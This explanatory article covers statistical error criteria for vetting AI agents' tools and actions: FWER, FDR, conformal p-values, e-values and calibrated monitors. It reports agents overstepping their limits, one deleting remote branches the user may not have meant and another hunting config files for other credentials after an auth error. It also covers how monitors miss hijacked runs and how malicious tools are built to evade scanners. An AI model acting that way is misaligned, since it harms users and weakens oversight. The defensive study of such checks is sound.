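# False blocks and missed hazards: choosing an error criterion for vetting AI agents' tools and actions

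## What is vetted and the two mistakes vetting can make

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works through a task over many steps, choosing which files to read, which commands to run and which outside services to call. Vetting means checking the agent's tools and actions before they can take effect. Before the agent starts, a person or a scanner decides which tools it may have. While it works, a gate allows or refuses each action it attempts. The evidence is imperfect at both points, so vetting refuses some harmless tools and actions and allows some harmful ones.

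Vetting a single tool is an ordinary judgement call, but an agent may have hundreds of tools and attempt thousands of actions. At that scale, even a careful check makes mistakes at a steady rate. Statisticians faced the same problem when they began running many tests at once, and they have several competing rules for how to count mistakes and how many to tolerate.

### Tools, skills and actions

A tool is a function or service that an agent can call. Many agents get their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting language-model applications to outside data and services. In the MCP specification, the application is a "host" that connects through "clients" to "servers", which can offer tools for the model to execute. One server might offer a tool that queries a customer database, and another might offer one that sends email. The model finds the available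 tools and decides which to call based on its interpretation of the user's request.

The specification equates tools with arbitrary code execution, and it requires applications to distrust a server's descriptions of how its tools behave unless they trust the server. Under the Model Context Protocol rules for tools, a server's list of tools may also change over time, so a check covers only the list as it stood when the check was made.

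In the open Agent Skills format, which the AI company Anthropic originally developed, a skill is a folder containing a file of written instructions and, optionally, scripts. At startup the agent loads only each skill's name and description. When a task matches a description, the agent reads the full instructions and follows them, running the scripts if needed. Most of a skill is therefore ordinary prose, which a virus scanner can do little to check. Koc, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *ClawHub Security Signals*, examined 67,453 skills from one public registry and attributed much of the risk to what the text tells a capable agent to do. From here on, "tool" includes skills.

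An action is one concrete call or command. It is distinct from the tool because a good tool can carry out a harmful action. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an account of the checks in the company's coding agent, gives examples adapted from an internal incident log. In one, a user asked the agent to "clean up old branches" (branches are parallel versions of a code base). The agent listed the branches on the remote server, matched them against a pattern and issued a delete, although the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. In another, the agent hit an authentication error and began searching configuration files for other credentials it could use. Any coding agent needs to be able to delete branches and search text, and scanning those functions in advance would not have revealed a problem.

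Admission is the decision, before use, to make a tool available to an agent. The registry that Koc and colleagues studied makes a version of this decision before it publishes a skill. Three scanners examine the package, and an automated reviewer uses their findings and the skill's origin to classify the skill as clean, suspicious or malicious. Users make the same decision each time they install a tool. Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025) recommends installing skills only from trusted sources and auditing skills from other sources file by file, checking for instructions that send the agent to unknown network addresses.

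An action gate is a check that allows or refuses each action just before it runs. For a long time the gate was a human clicking "approve", and Claude Code still works this way by default. Users accept 93% of those prompts, and over time they stop reading them closely. Claude Code's automatic mode replaces the human with a classifier, which is itself a language model. File reads and searches skip the classifier, as do edits inside the project folder, which the user can review and reverse later. Nearly everything else goes to the classifier, which receives the user's messages and the agent's commands and allows or refuses each command.

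The two checks rely on different evidence. A reviewer at admission can read all of a tool's code but has to guess how it will be used. The gate receives the exact command and the user's request but must return a decision almost immediately.

### Four outcomes

Each vetting decision lands in one of four cells. The letters stand for counts.

| | Vetting allows it | Vetting refuses it |
|---|---|---|
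| **Safe tool or action** | *A*: rightly allowed | *B*: false blocks |
| **Unsafe tool or action** | *M*: missed hazards | *C*: caught hazards |

A false block is a safe tool or action that vetting refuses. A missed hazard is an unsafe one that vetting lets through. Whoever runs the vetting sees only how many items passed and how many were refused. They don't know how many of the refused items were safe or how many of the passed items were unsafe unless someone investigates further or something goes wrong.

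The table also depends on a settled definition of "unsafe". Koc and colleagues argue that the trustworthiness of a skill depends on how its declared purpose, the authority it requests and the setting in which it is used fit together. A skill with sweeping powers can be legitimate in one company and reckless in another. Someone therefore has to decide what counts as unsafe before the statistics can be applied.

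Error rates can be calculated along the rows or down the columns, and people often confuse the two. Along the rows, *B*/(*A*+*B*) is the share of safe items that vetting refuses, usually called the false-positive rate, and *M*/(*M*+*C*) is the share of unsafe items that it allows, the false-negative rate. Anthropic measures its gate with these two rates. Down the columns, *B*/(*B*+*C*) is the share of refusals that are mistaken, and *M*/(*A*+*M*) is the share of allowed items that are unsafe. The column rates depend on both the quality of the scanner and the base rate, which is the share of all vetted items that are unsafe. If nearly all the tools a scanner examines are safe, most of its refusals can be mistaken even when it refuses only 5% of safe tools.

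### Tests and their error rates

A statistical test starts from a null hypothesis, a claim that stands until evidence overturns it. In vetting, the claim is either "this tool is safe" or "this tool is unsafe". The strength of the evidence against it comes as a p-value:

*p* = P(evidence at least as strong against the null as that observed, if the null is true)

Turning a scanner's output into a valid p-value is a separate step, which usually requires labelled past cases. The vetter then chooses a level α, often 0.05, and rejects the null hypothesis if *p* is at or below α. If the null is true, the probability of falsely rejecting it is at most α. Statisticians also call a rejection a discovery, even when it means finding that a calendar tool is harmless, and the same formulas apply.

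The chance of rejecting a null that deserves it is the power of the test:

power = P(reject the null, if the null is false)

Power depends on α and on how informative the evidence is, so nobody sets it directly. *How many to sample?*, a statistical guide to monitoring animal welfare, explains that a higher α brings both more power and more false rejections.

With many tests, one has to decide what to count. Suppose there are *m* tests, of which *R* end in rejection, and *V* of those rejections are false. The family-wise error rate (FWER) is the probability of at least one false rejection in the whole set:

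FWER = P(*V* ≥ 1)

A different quantity comes from Benjamini and Hochberg (1995), in *Controlling the False Discovery Rate*, the paper that made it a standard tool. They began with the share of the rejections actually made that are false, now known as the false discovery proportion (FDP), and took its expected value, the false discovery rate (FDR):

FDP = *V*/*R*, counted as 0 if there are no rejections

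FDR = E(FDP)

The expected value is an average over hypothetical repetitions of the whole procedure, so an FDR of 5% allows a fifth of the rejections in one batch to be false, as long as the average across batches is no more than 5%. Benjamini and Hochberg would have preferred to cap the proportion in every batch, but they showed that this is impossible. If every null hypothesis is true, a single rejection makes the proportion 100%, and no procedure that ever rejects anything can rule that out.

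When every null is true, every rejection is false, so the proportion of rejections that are false is 1 if there is any rejection and 0 otherwise. The average of this proportion, the FDR, therefore equals the probability of at least one false rejection, the FWER. When some nulls are false, correct rejections can lower the proportion, so the FDR is at most the FWER. Any procedure that keeps the FWER below 5% therefore also keeps the FDR below 5%, but the reverse does not hold.

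### The null decides which mistake the guarantee covers

α, FWER and FDR all count false rejections. Not one of them contains a term for the nulls that a test should have rejected and did not. Whether a promise such as "error rate below 5%" protects users from dangerous tools or protects tools from unfair refusal therefore depends on the null hypothesis, which the promise often leaves out.

Suppose the null hypothesis is that a tool is safe. Rejecting the null then means refusing the tool, and a false rejection is a false block. In the table's notation, *V* is *B* and *R* is *B*+*C*. The guarantee limits how many safe tools vetting refuses, but the number of unsafe tools it admits depends on the test's power.

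If a tool instead counts as unsafe until shown safe, rejecting the null means admitting the tool, and a false rejection is a missed hazard. *V* is then *M*, and *R* is *A*+*M*. The guarantee limits missed hazards, and false blocks depend on power.

Environmental regulators have faced this choice for decades. The US Environmental Protection Agency's guidance for reviewers of environmental data distinguishes "proof of safety", where the null hypothesis assumes a problem, from "proof of hazard", where it assumes there is none. EPA (2006) warns that choosing either null builds in a preference about which outcome to accept when the evidence is not compelling. Official programmes use both approaches. A survey of a former nuclear site typically starts from the hypothesis that the remaining radioactivity exceeds the limit, and the data have to show otherwise. A toxicity test on waste water starts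 from the hypothesis that the water is not toxic. In some programmes, regulation or guidance fixes the null in advance so that nobody picks it to suit a particular case.

The guidance also states that failing to reject a null is no evidence that the null is true, since the sample may have been too small. Scientists can leave the question open, but vetting has to end in a decision. If the scanner's result is inconclusive, vetting admits the tool when the null is "safe" and blocks it when the null is "unsafe".

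### Five hundred tools, tested both ways

Take 500 tools, of which 10 are unsafe, and test each one at α = 0.05 with no adjustment for the number of tests.

If the null hypothesis is that a tool is safe, each of the 490 safe tools has a 5% chance of being falsely blocked, which gives 24.5 false blocks on average. If the test also catches 8 of the 10 unsafe tools, vetting blocks about 32.5 tools, and 75% of those are false blocks. If the tests are independent, the chance of no false blocks at all is about one in eighty billion. The agent can still use the two unsafe tools that the test missed, because the 5% limit applies only to false blocks.

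With "unsafe" as the null, the 5% applies to the 10 unsafe tools, so on average 0.5 of them are approved. If the tests are independent, the chance that at least one is approved is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40%. The number of false blocks now depends on how often the test clears a safe tool. If it does so 80% of the time, it blocks 98 safe tools.

| | Null: "this tool is safe" | Null: "this tool is unsafe" |
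|---|---|---|
| Safe tools admitted | 465.5 | 392 |
| False blocks | 24.5 | 98 |
| Missed hazards | 2 | 0.5 |
| Caught hazards | 8 | 9.5 |
| Share of refusals that are mistaken | 75% | 91% |
| Share of admitted tools that are unsafe | 0.43% | 0.13% |
| Chance of at least one false rejection, if tests are independent | almost 100% | 40% |

Both columns could describe the same scanner at two different thresholds. Going from the left column to the right removes 1.5 missed hazards and adds 73.5 false blocks, or 49 more safe tools blocked for each additional unsafe one kept out. Whether that is a good trade depends on the tools involved. It probably is if the unsafe tool steals credentials and the 49 safe ones are near-duplicates of tools the agent already has.

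The 40% figure assumes independence, but the average of 0.5 does not. The online notebook *Multiple Testing, Multiple Comparisons* (2024) explains that the chance of at least one false positive among many true nulls lies between α and α times their number, depending on how the tests are related. For ten unsafe tools, the range is 5% to 50%. If one person wrote all ten with the same trick for hiding the payload, the scanner might miss all of them or none. The chance of any getting in would then be only 5%, but if one got in, all ten would.

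These guarantees would hold even if the scanner were replaced with a random number generator that rejects the null 5% of the time, whatever the tool. With "safe" as the null, it would refuse 25 tools at random and meet the guarantee about false blocks, but admit 9.5 of the 10 unsafe tools on average. With "unsafe" as the null, it would admit 25 tools at random and meet the guarantee about missed hazards, but block 465.5 safe tools on average, which would leave the agent close to useless. Limiting the mistake that a guarantee does not cover requires a scanner that can distinguish safe tools from unsafe ones.

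### Where the burden of proof might sit

Nothing requires admission and the action gate to use the same null, and there are reasons why they might not.

Once a tool is admitted, the agent may call it thousands of times, and nobody may look at it again until something breaks. The tool's publisher wants it admitted, can supply evidence and can usually wait. Much the same is true of drugs, pesticides and food additives in the European Union. According to *Doxastic Precautionary Principle as Political Encroachment*, prior approval there treats such a product as hazardous until the business behind it shows otherwise, while consumers or public authorities may have to demonstrate the risk of products outside any approval procedure.

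Making harm the null hypothesis also changes who bears the consequences of weak evidence. If a product's makers presume it safe, a weak study will probably find no harm and the product stays in use, whereas a weak study of a product presumed harmful fails to clear it. *The use of statistical tools in field testing of putative effects*, which concerns trials of genetically modified crops, counts this as the advantage of making harm the null, because anyone who wants to demonstrate safety has to run experiments with enough power to do it. A publisher would have the same burden at a tool registry whose null is "unsafe".

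An agent cannot run a study in the middle of a task to show that its next step is safe. Much of what it does is reading and searching, and a gate that presumed every such step unsafe would mostly produce false blocks. Claude Code therefore assigns the burden of proof by type of action. Its defaults work like null hypotheses, although the gate computes no p-values. Reading a file counts as safe without a test. When a riskier command reaches the classifier, anything the agent chose on its own counts as unauthorized until the user says otherwise. Anthropic can be strict there because a false block typically leads to a single retry. The agent is told why it was refused and usually finds another route. After three refusals in a row, or twenty in a session, the system stops the agent and turns to a human.

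Someone who gives most weight to what happens after a missed hazard would choose the opposite arrangement, with lenient admission and a gate that is strict at least for irreversible actions. A bad tool that gets through admission may still be checked at the gate each time the agent calls it, although a gate that sees only the call can miss what the tool does internally. An action that gets through the gate often faces no further check, and some actions, such as destroying the only copy of a file, can't be undone.

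Whether tools are presumed safe or unsafe, a flat 0.05 threshold for each test ignores how many tests there are and how serious each mistake is. There are four alternatives. Family-wise control caps the probability of making any false rejection, which is the probability of admitting any unsafe tool if the null hypothesis is "unsafe". False discovery rate control, the approach of Benjamini and Hochberg, allows some false rejections but caps their expected share of all rejections. Online error budgets, such as alpha-investing and the LORD method, are for tests that arrive one after another. Each test uses up some of a stock of permitted error, and each rejection restores some. *Structural Enforcement of Statistical Rigor in AI-Driven Discovery* (2025) builds LORD into software for automated research. Case-by-case thresholds allow or refuse each item according to the expected loss from being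 wrong either way, with no common error rate. *Null Hypothesis Testing ≠ Scientific Inference* quotes a similar, older view that one should accept or reject hypotheses so as to maximise the expected good.

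## How test results and scanner scores become statistical evidence

Every error criterion needs valid evidence about each tool or action, meaning evidence that keeps false rejections to the chosen α. A raw scanner score doesn't guarantee this. A scanner that gives a calendar tool a risk score of 0.03 may be very good at ranking dangerous tools above harmless ones, but we can't interpret the 0.03 as an error rate. The simplest of several ways to get valid evidence doesn't use a scanner.

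### Trials without a failure

Suppose a tester runs a tool *n* times in a sandbox, an isolated environment where it can do no lasting damage, and sees no harm. Let the null hypothesis be that the tool does something hazardous in at least a share *r* of its uses. If the hazard rate is exactly *r* and the trials are independent, all *n* trials come out clean with probability (1 − *r*)ⁿ. At any higher rate a clean record is less likely still, so the p-value is

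*p* = (1 − *r*)ⁿ

A tool that does harm in 1% of its uses would pass 100 trials without causing harm about 37% of the time, so 100 clean trials give a p-value of 0.37 against a hazard rate of 1%. Getting the p-value down to 0.05 takes 299 clean trials for a hazard rate of 1% and 2,995 for a rate of 0.1%. In general, it takes about 3 divided by *r*, where *r* is the hazard rate. Correcting for testing 500 tools at once would raise the number further.

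The tester also has to consider how often the tool will be used when choosing *r*. A busy agent might call a tool a thousand times in a day. If the tool's hazard rate is 0.9%, it satisfies a 1% limit but still causes about nine incidents in those calls.

Someone has to decide whether each trial was clean, and with thousands of trials that someone is often another language model. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, worked out what a fallible judge does to this kind of test. Their null hypothesis is that a model's failure rate is at least some limit, and they certify the model by rejecting it. The share of trials that the judge flags is

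share flagged = FPR + (TPR − FPR) × true failure rate

where TPR is the share of real failures that the judge flags and FPR is the share of clean trials that it flags by mistake. Take a judge that never flags a clean trial but notices only half of the failures. It flags a tool with a 1% hazard rate in only 0.5% of trials, so 299 trials without a flag give a p-value of 0.22 and not 0.05.

Feng and colleagues correct for this by having people label a small sample, estimating the judge's two rates from it, and adjusting the threshold to match, with an extra margin for uncertainty in the estimates. In their experiments on toxic comments and hate speech, the corrected test kept false certifications to the intended 5%. It has less power than a test given the judge's exact error rates, and with a poor judge it does worse than a test that uses only the human labels. Feng and colleagues acknowledge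 that the 5% limit rests on approximations that may be less precise when failures are rare. This matters a good deal for vetting because a tool worth admitting rarely fails.

### Ranking a score against known cases

Thousands of sandbox trials for every tool in a registry would be slow and expensive. A scanner's score is much cheaper. To turn it into a p-value, the vetter compares it with the scores that the same scanner gave to a calibration set, a collection of *n* labelled past cases for which the null hypothesis holds. The result is a conformal p-value:

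*p* = (1 + number of calibration cases that score at least as strongly against the null) / (*n* + 1)

Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026) used this formula in *ConformalGuard* to filter email. Their null was "this email is legitimate", and their calibration set was 2,000 legitimate emails. If the null is "this tool is unsafe", the calibration set has to consist of unsafe tools, and a low risk score is evidence against the null. For example, if three of 199 tools known to be unsafe have risk scores no higher than the new tool's, the p-value is (3 + 1)/(199 + 1), or 0.02, and vetting admits the tool at α = 0.05.

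This is valid because an unsafe new tool, if nothing sets it apart from the other 199, is equally likely to take any of the 200 places when they are all ranked by risk score. Only the ten lowest places give a p-value of 0.05 or less, so the new tool gets such a p-value with probability 10/200, or 5%. This holds however good or bad the scanner is. Ties only make false rejections rarer, because the formula gives the new tool the less favourable place.

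Exchangeability is the condition that nothing sets the new case apart from the calibration cases. Formally, all orderings of the *n* + 1 cases must be equally probable. Independent draws from one unchanging population meet this condition. Last year's malicious tools may not be exchangeable with this year's if the new ones come from different authors with different aims. The scores must also come from the same version of the same scanner, since scanners often disagree about a tool.

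The p-value can never fall below 1/(*n* + 1), because the count in the numerator cannot go below zero. Even a tool that looks cleaner than all 199 unsafe ones gets 0.005, because an unsafe tool had a 1 in 200 chance of coming out cleanest, and 199 cases cannot support a stronger claim. With only ten known unsafe tools, the minimum is 1/11, about 9%, so vetting at the 5% level could never admit anything, however good the scanner. This makes it harder to use "unsafe" as the null, since confirmed malicious tools are usually much harder to collect than harmless ones.

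The floor makes 19 calibration cases enough for α = 0.05, but only on average over possible calibration sets. Suppose a monitor raises an alarm whenever a score exceeds those of all 19 safe calibration cases. Its false-alarm rate averages 5%, but for 38% of calibration sets (0.95¹⁹) the true rate is above 5%. An operator with only one calibration set may want more assurance. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) requires 95% confidence that the rate is within the limit, which takes 59 independent safe cases by the clean-trial formula with *r* = 5%.

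### Evidence that can be multiplied

Both kinds of p-value assume that the tester fixes the number of trials or the calibration set in advance, but evidence about a tool tends to arrive over time. P-values from separate tests also can't simply be multiplied together. Two independent p-values of 0.2 have a product of 0.04, but if the null hypothesis is true, a product of 0.04 or less occurs about 17% of the time.

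An e-value is a non-negative number whose average is at most 1 when the null hypothesis is true. It behaves like the payoff from staking 1 on a bet against the null. The gambler cannot expect a profit if the null is true, even by reinvesting, so a large profit is evidence that the null is false. An e-value reaches 1/α with probability at most α under the null, so a test at level α rejects when the e-value reaches 1/α (20 for α = 0.05). Successive e-values can be multiplied as long as each one averages at most 1 under the null, given everything that came before.

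The sandbox trials show how this works. Take the null that the hazard rate is at least *r*, and bet that the rate is some lower number *q*. Each clean trial multiplies the running total by (1 − *q*)/(1 − *r*), and each hazard multiplies it by *q*/*r*. If the true rate is *r*, the average factor is

(1 − *r*) × (1 − *q*)/(1 − *r*) + *r* × *q*/*r* = 1

and for higher rates it is below 1, as the definition requires. With *q* = 0 the total after *n* clean trials is 1/(1 − *r*)ⁿ, the reciprocal of the p-value, and for *r* = 1% it passes 20 after the same 299 trials. A single hazard then reduces the total to zero for good. With *q* = 0.1% the total needs 332 clean trials to reach 20, but a hazard only divides it by ten, which another 254 clean trials make good.

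Using e-values takes more trials, but the tester can check their running product as often as they like and stop when it reaches 20. Someone who recalculates an ordinary p-value after every batch and stops at the first one below 0.05 will reject true nulls more than 5% of the time. The running product avoids this because, under the null, the chance that it *ever* reaches 1/α is at most α.

Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026) tested E-valuator, an existing monitor of this kind, in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*. After each step of a language model's output, E-valuator calculates how probable the verifier's scores so far would be if the output were going wrong, and divides that by how probable they would be if it were not. It raises an alarm when the ratio reaches 1/α. Nobody knows the two probabilities exactly, so trained classifiers estimate the ratio, and the guarantee no longer strictly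 applies. With one of the two models they monitored on mathematics problems, E-valuator raised more false alarms than its limits of 5% and 10% allowed.

### Capping false alarms or missed detections

Schirmer and colleagues were mainly interested in something simpler, a monitor with one fixed threshold. A separate verifier model scores each step of a solution, and the monitor raises an alarm the first time a score falls below the threshold. To cap false alarms at a level ε, they ran the monitor on *n* correct solutions and chose the most sensitive threshold for which

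(false alarms among the *n* solutions + 1) / (*n* + 1) ≤ ε

To cap missed detections, they applied the same procedure to incorrect solutions, counting misses and choosing the *least* sensitive threshold that met the limit. The extra 1 gives ε the same minimum as a conformal p-value.

Both caps held in the experiments, but a single threshold can cap only one error rate, and the other depends on the verifier's quality. On solutions by Mistral-7B, an older open model that got 26% of the problems right, monitors allowed to flag up to about 30% of the correct answers caught more than 90% of the wrong ones. When Schirmer and colleagues replaced the verifier with the model's own token probabilities, which required no extra computation, the monitors caught only about half of the wrong answers at the same limit.

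For a given cap on misses, the false-alarm rate was higher for Claude Haiku 4.5, which solved 90% of the problems, than for Mistral. The rate counts only correct solutions, so solving more problems cannot directly raise it. One possible reason is that a stronger model's mistakes are harder to tell from good work. Another is that a model with few mistakes supplies few incorrect solutions for calibration, which makes the threshold more cautious.

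An action gate with error rates like those on the Mistral problems would be hard to use. If 990 of every 1,000 actions were safe, it would block 297 of the safe actions and catch nine of the ten hazardous ones.

Operators also need to decide whether the error limit applies to each check or to the whole output. As Gao points out, a safe task that passes through ten independent checks, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, has a 40% chance of at least one false alarm, just as ten unsafe tools had a 40% chance that at least one would be approved. Schirmer and colleagues avoid this by treating a whole output as one case. Calibrating the threshold on the most alarming step in each safe output limits the rate of false alarms per output, however many steps there are.

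### Budgets met by never raising an alarm

*PrefixGuard* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to agents. Its monitors read an agent's run as it unfolds and warn if the run seems likely to fail. The warning threshold is calibrated on the highest risk score in each successful run, so that about 90% of successful runs would stay below it and about 10% would trigger a false alarm.

For comparison with their main monitor, they also trained 48 versions of a much simpler one, which sorts every possible run history into at most a few dozen states and gives each state one risk score. Of these versions, 25 never raised an alarm on any test run, so they met the false-alarm budget but detected nothing. Too many successful runs had passed through the riskiest state for an alarm there to stay within the budget, and no state had a higher score, so the calibration procedure set the threshold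 above every score these versions could give.

The main monitor, whose scores vary continuously, did much better, catching between 56% and 93% of failing runs depending on the benchmark. But on the customer-service benchmark τ²-Bench, all 18 trained versions exceeded the 10% budget, with averages between 10.8% and 13.1%. They shared the same calibration and test runs, so one unlucky split may account for much of the overshoot.

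Coarse scores cause a milder form of the same problem. Bista and colleagues asked two general-purpose models for the probability that an email was phishing. Across nearly 40,000 emails, Claude Sonnet 4 gave only 11 different values and GPT-4o only 10. A threshold has to fall between two of those values, so few false-positive rates are possible. With a false-positive target of 1%, conformal calibration cut GPT-4o's false positives from 1.5% to 0.1%, well below the target, but it also cut the share of phishing and spam emails caught from 89% to 56%. Averaging three randomised runs gave 105 distinct scores and raised the catch rate to 73%, with false positives at 0.5%. Calibration reduced Claude Sonnet 4's catch rate less, from 94% to 88%, as its false positives fell from 4.0% to 0.8%.

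A monitor that ranks runs well can still miss every hazard at its calibrated threshold. Gao studied monitors that read a language model's internal activations. On a test of hijacked agents, one monitor would score a randomly chosen unsafe run above a randomly chosen safe one 92% of the time. At a threshold calibrated for 5% false alarms, it caught none of the 38 cases that contained an unsafe attempt. Another of Gao's tests had only 23 safe calibration cases, too few to set a threshold for even a 10% limit, so the monitor flagged nothing. Gao reported this as an abstention, not as a false-alarm rate of zero. A report on any calibrated gate should do the same, and should give the detection rate next to the error rate that the gate is meant to control.

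### Unfamiliar tools, drift and noise

On the hijacked-agent test, two of Gao's monitors had false alarm rates of 18.7% and 20%, although their thresholds were set to give 10%. If the calibration and test cases had come from the same population, the chance of a rate of 18.7% or higher would have been about 0.2%. It is much more likely that they came from different populations, which violates exchangeability.

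*Beyond Aggregate Risk* (Rahman, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) tested more systematically what happens when conditions change. The study calibrated a gate that judges each field of a tool call separately. When a call sends an email, for example, text from a web page may reasonably influence the body but should never determine the recipient. A limit on the average over all fields can hide this difference. Recipients, payment accounts and other "target" fields made up about 12% of the fields in the data, so an average limit of 1% could allow hostile text to control about 8% of them. In one experiment with a 10% limit on the average, the overall rate was only 2.9%, but the gate let through every attacked target field.

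Rahman and colleagues therefore gave each type of field its own calibration set and threshold, which brings back the floor of 1/(*n* + 1). With five calibration cases, the lowest certifiable limit is 16.7%. Fields holding passwords and other credentials were so rare (0 to 22 per calibration set) that they had to share a threshold with other high-risk fields, so the guarantee covers the group, not credentials alone. Certifying credentials separately at 1% with 95% confidence would take about 300 cases, about the same as the clean-trial formula gives.

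To check whether the thresholds work on unfamiliar tools, Rahman and colleagues calibrated them on three of the four tool suites in AgentDojo, a benchmark of agents under attack, and tested them on the fourth. Holding out each suite in turn for six language models gave 24 combinations. The limit was that at most 2% of target fields could be both corrupted and allowed.

| Type of threshold | Combinations within the 2% limit | Worst violation rate | Harmless fields blocked or changed |
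|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed threshold for all fields | 14 of 24 | 5.8% | 9.3% |
| One threshold, calibrated on whole calls | 12 of 24 | 5.0% | 38.6% |
| Fixed threshold for each type of field | 19 of 24 | 3.8% | 33.0% |
| Calibrated threshold for each type of field | 24 of 24 | 1.5% | 42.2% |

The per-field gate stayed within the limit every time, but Rahman and colleagues note that no guarantee carried over to the unseen suite, so the result describes only these four suites. The gate also interfered with 42.2% of harmless fields, and a gate that blocks that much can more easily stay within the limit when conditions change.

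To simulate drift, they added noise to the detector's scores in nine stages. The violation rate of a single frozen threshold rose from 1.7% to 5.7%, and only one stage was within the 2% limit. Per-field thresholds recalibrated at each stage kept the rate between 0.1% and 0.5%. Frozen per-field thresholds also stayed within the limit, at 0.5% to 1.0%, so most of the improvement came from separating the types of field, and the rest from recalibration. In a separate test over a range of noise levels, the recalibrated per-field thresholds met the limit in 95% to 100% of cases, compared with 45% to 63% for the frozen single threshold. Each recalibration needs fresh labelled cases from the new conditions, which an operator may not have outside an experiment.

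How strict the 2% limit is depends on how common attacks are, because the rate counts all target fields, attacked or not. In these data, attackers went after 85% to 94% of the fields. If they went after only 1%, a gate that allowed everything would meet the limit. Calibrating only on attacked fields, which Rahman and colleagues describe as an alternative, removes this dependence.

### Tools that change, and tools written to pass

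If a publisher changes a tool after approval, the 299 clean trials and the scanner's score are evidence only about the old version. Even a small change makes it a new tool for statistical purposes, and it needs new tests, because one altered line can matter more than a complete rewrite. Changing the scanner has a similar effect, because the calibration scores came from the old scanner. Bista and colleagues advise freezing the updated scorer, collecting fresh legitimate cases and recalculating every rank before using it.

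When the population changes, an error limit of α rises to at most α + ε, where ε is the distance between the old and new populations on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (completely different). Bista and colleagues saw a modest increase of this kind when they calibrated on legitimate emails from one source and tested on legitimate emails from another. One scorer's false positive rate reached 2.1%, against a target of 1%. The formula is little help in advance because nobody can measure the distance to tools that do not exist yet.

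The ranking argument assumes that a new unsafe tool is a random draw from the same population as the known unsafe ones. This assumption fails when someone designs a tool to look harmless. The tool's low risk score is then partly a result of that design, and comparing it with the scores of older malicious tools, whose authors may have faced a weaker scanner or none, gives a p-value that is too small by an unknown amount. Clean trials have the same weakness, since they put an upper limit on the hazard rate only under the conditions of the trial.

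How much this matters depends on the null hypothesis. If the null is "safe", the guarantee concerns harmless tools, whose publishers mostly have no reason to disguise anything. Attackers can still make vetting catch fewer hazards, but they cannot raise the share of safe tools it blocks unless they corrupt the calibration set, a risk that Bista and colleagues mention. If the null is "unsafe", the guarantee caps missed hazards, which is probably what users want most. Attackers can undermine this guarantee, and have every reason to, because it concerns their own tools.

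Rahman and colleagues measured part of this effect. When attackers chose the attacks that were hardest for the detector to catch, a frozen single threshold let through between 3.6% and 6.5% of target fields, against the limit of 2%, while the per-field gate let through none. In a harsher test, the attacks changed so much that the detector's score carried almost no information. The frozen threshold then let through 4.8% on average and 60% in the worst case. Recalibrating the per-field gate on labelled examples of the new attacks brought the rate down to 0.04%, but the gate then blocked or changed 84% of harmless fields. An operator could not recalibrate this way on the first day of such an attack, because labelled examples exist only after somebody has recognised it.

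## The case for admitting no unsafe tool: family-wise control

Suppose an agent holds the passwords to a company's email, code and bank account. One malicious tool can copy them all and send them to a stranger, and a second malicious tool can then do little extra damage. If the loss is the same amount *L* whether one unsafe tool gets in or ten do, then

expected loss = *L* × P(at least one unsafe tool admitted)

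If admitting one or more unsafe tools causes a loss *L*, the expected loss is *L* times the probability of admitting at least one. With "this tool is unsafe" as the null hypothesis, that probability is the family-wise error rate, so capping it at 5% caps the expected loss at 5% of *L*. Capping the share of admitted tools that are unsafe gives no such protection. If an agent has 400 tools and 1% of them are unsafe, it has four unsafe tools, and any one of them is enough to cause the loss.

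Drug regulators reason in much the same way. A trial may measure a drug's effect on several outcomes, called endpoints, and success on any one of them may be enough for approval. In *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (2022), the US Food and Drug Administration says it wants to minimize the chance of "a false favorable conclusion" about any of a trial's primary or secondary endpoints. A useless drug tested on one endpoint has a 2.5% chance of appearing to work. With ten independent endpoints, its chance of appearing to work on at least one is about 22%. Someone who uploads ten variants of a malicious tool to a registry similarly has more chances to succeed, because only one has to get through.

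The FDA does not ask for a multiple-testing correction when a drug has to succeed on every endpoint, because there is only one route to approval. The same reasoning applies to a tool that must pass separate checks for data theft, file deletion and hidden code. A tool that is unsafe in one of those respects can be admitted only if that check misses the hazard, so if each check misses its hazard at most 5% of the time, the chance of admitting the tool is also at most 5%. But safe tools also have to pass every check, so each added check can block more of them. In the FDA's example, two independent tests with 80% power each both succeed only 64% of the time.

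*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) also uses family-wise control, in machine learning, to certify a model's settings, such as the score above which a gate refuses an action. The null hypothesis for each candidate setting is that its error rate exceeds a chosen limit, so rejecting the null certifies the setting. If the family-wise error rate is at most δ, then with probability at least 1 − δ every certified setting meets the limit. The user can pick any of them, even the one that did best on the same calibration data, without weakening the guarantee.

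That freedom is valuable for tools because an agent chooses among them by their descriptions, and attackers write the descriptions of their own tools. If every admitted tool is safe, it doesn't matter how the agent chooses. Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, describe how selection can go wrong without that guarantee. Someone who estimates the risk of many candidate policies for an agent, then deploys the boldest one that still looks safe, will tend to pick one whose risk was underestimated. Their method caps the expected rate of violations under the policy finally chosen, so family-wise control is not the only solution to the selection problem.

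### Bonferroni and Holm

The Bonferroni method divides α by the number of tests, *m*, and admits only tools with p-values of at most α/*m*. Holm's method relaxes the limit as it goes. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, compares the first with α/*m*, the second with α/(*m* − 1), the third with α/(*m* − 2) and so on, and stops at the first one above its limit. Here are both methods applied to five tools at α = 0.05:

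| Tool | p-value | Bonferroni limit | Bonferroni decision | Holm limit | Holm decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar | 0.004 | 0.0100 | admit | 0.0100 | admit |
| Unit converter | 0.011 | 0.0100 | refuse | 0.0125 | admit |
| Map search | 0.015 | 0.0100 | refuse | 0.0167 | admit |
| Email | 0.030 | 0.0100 | refuse | 0.0250 | refuse and stop |
| Web scraper | 0.200 | 0.0100 | refuse | not reached | refuse |

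Uncorrected tests would admit the first four.

Bonferroni works because each unsafe tool has a probability of at most α/*m* of getting a p-value of α/*m* or less. The chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances. With *N* unsafe tools among the *m* tested, the chance of admitting any is therefore at most *N* × α/*m*, which cannot exceed α.

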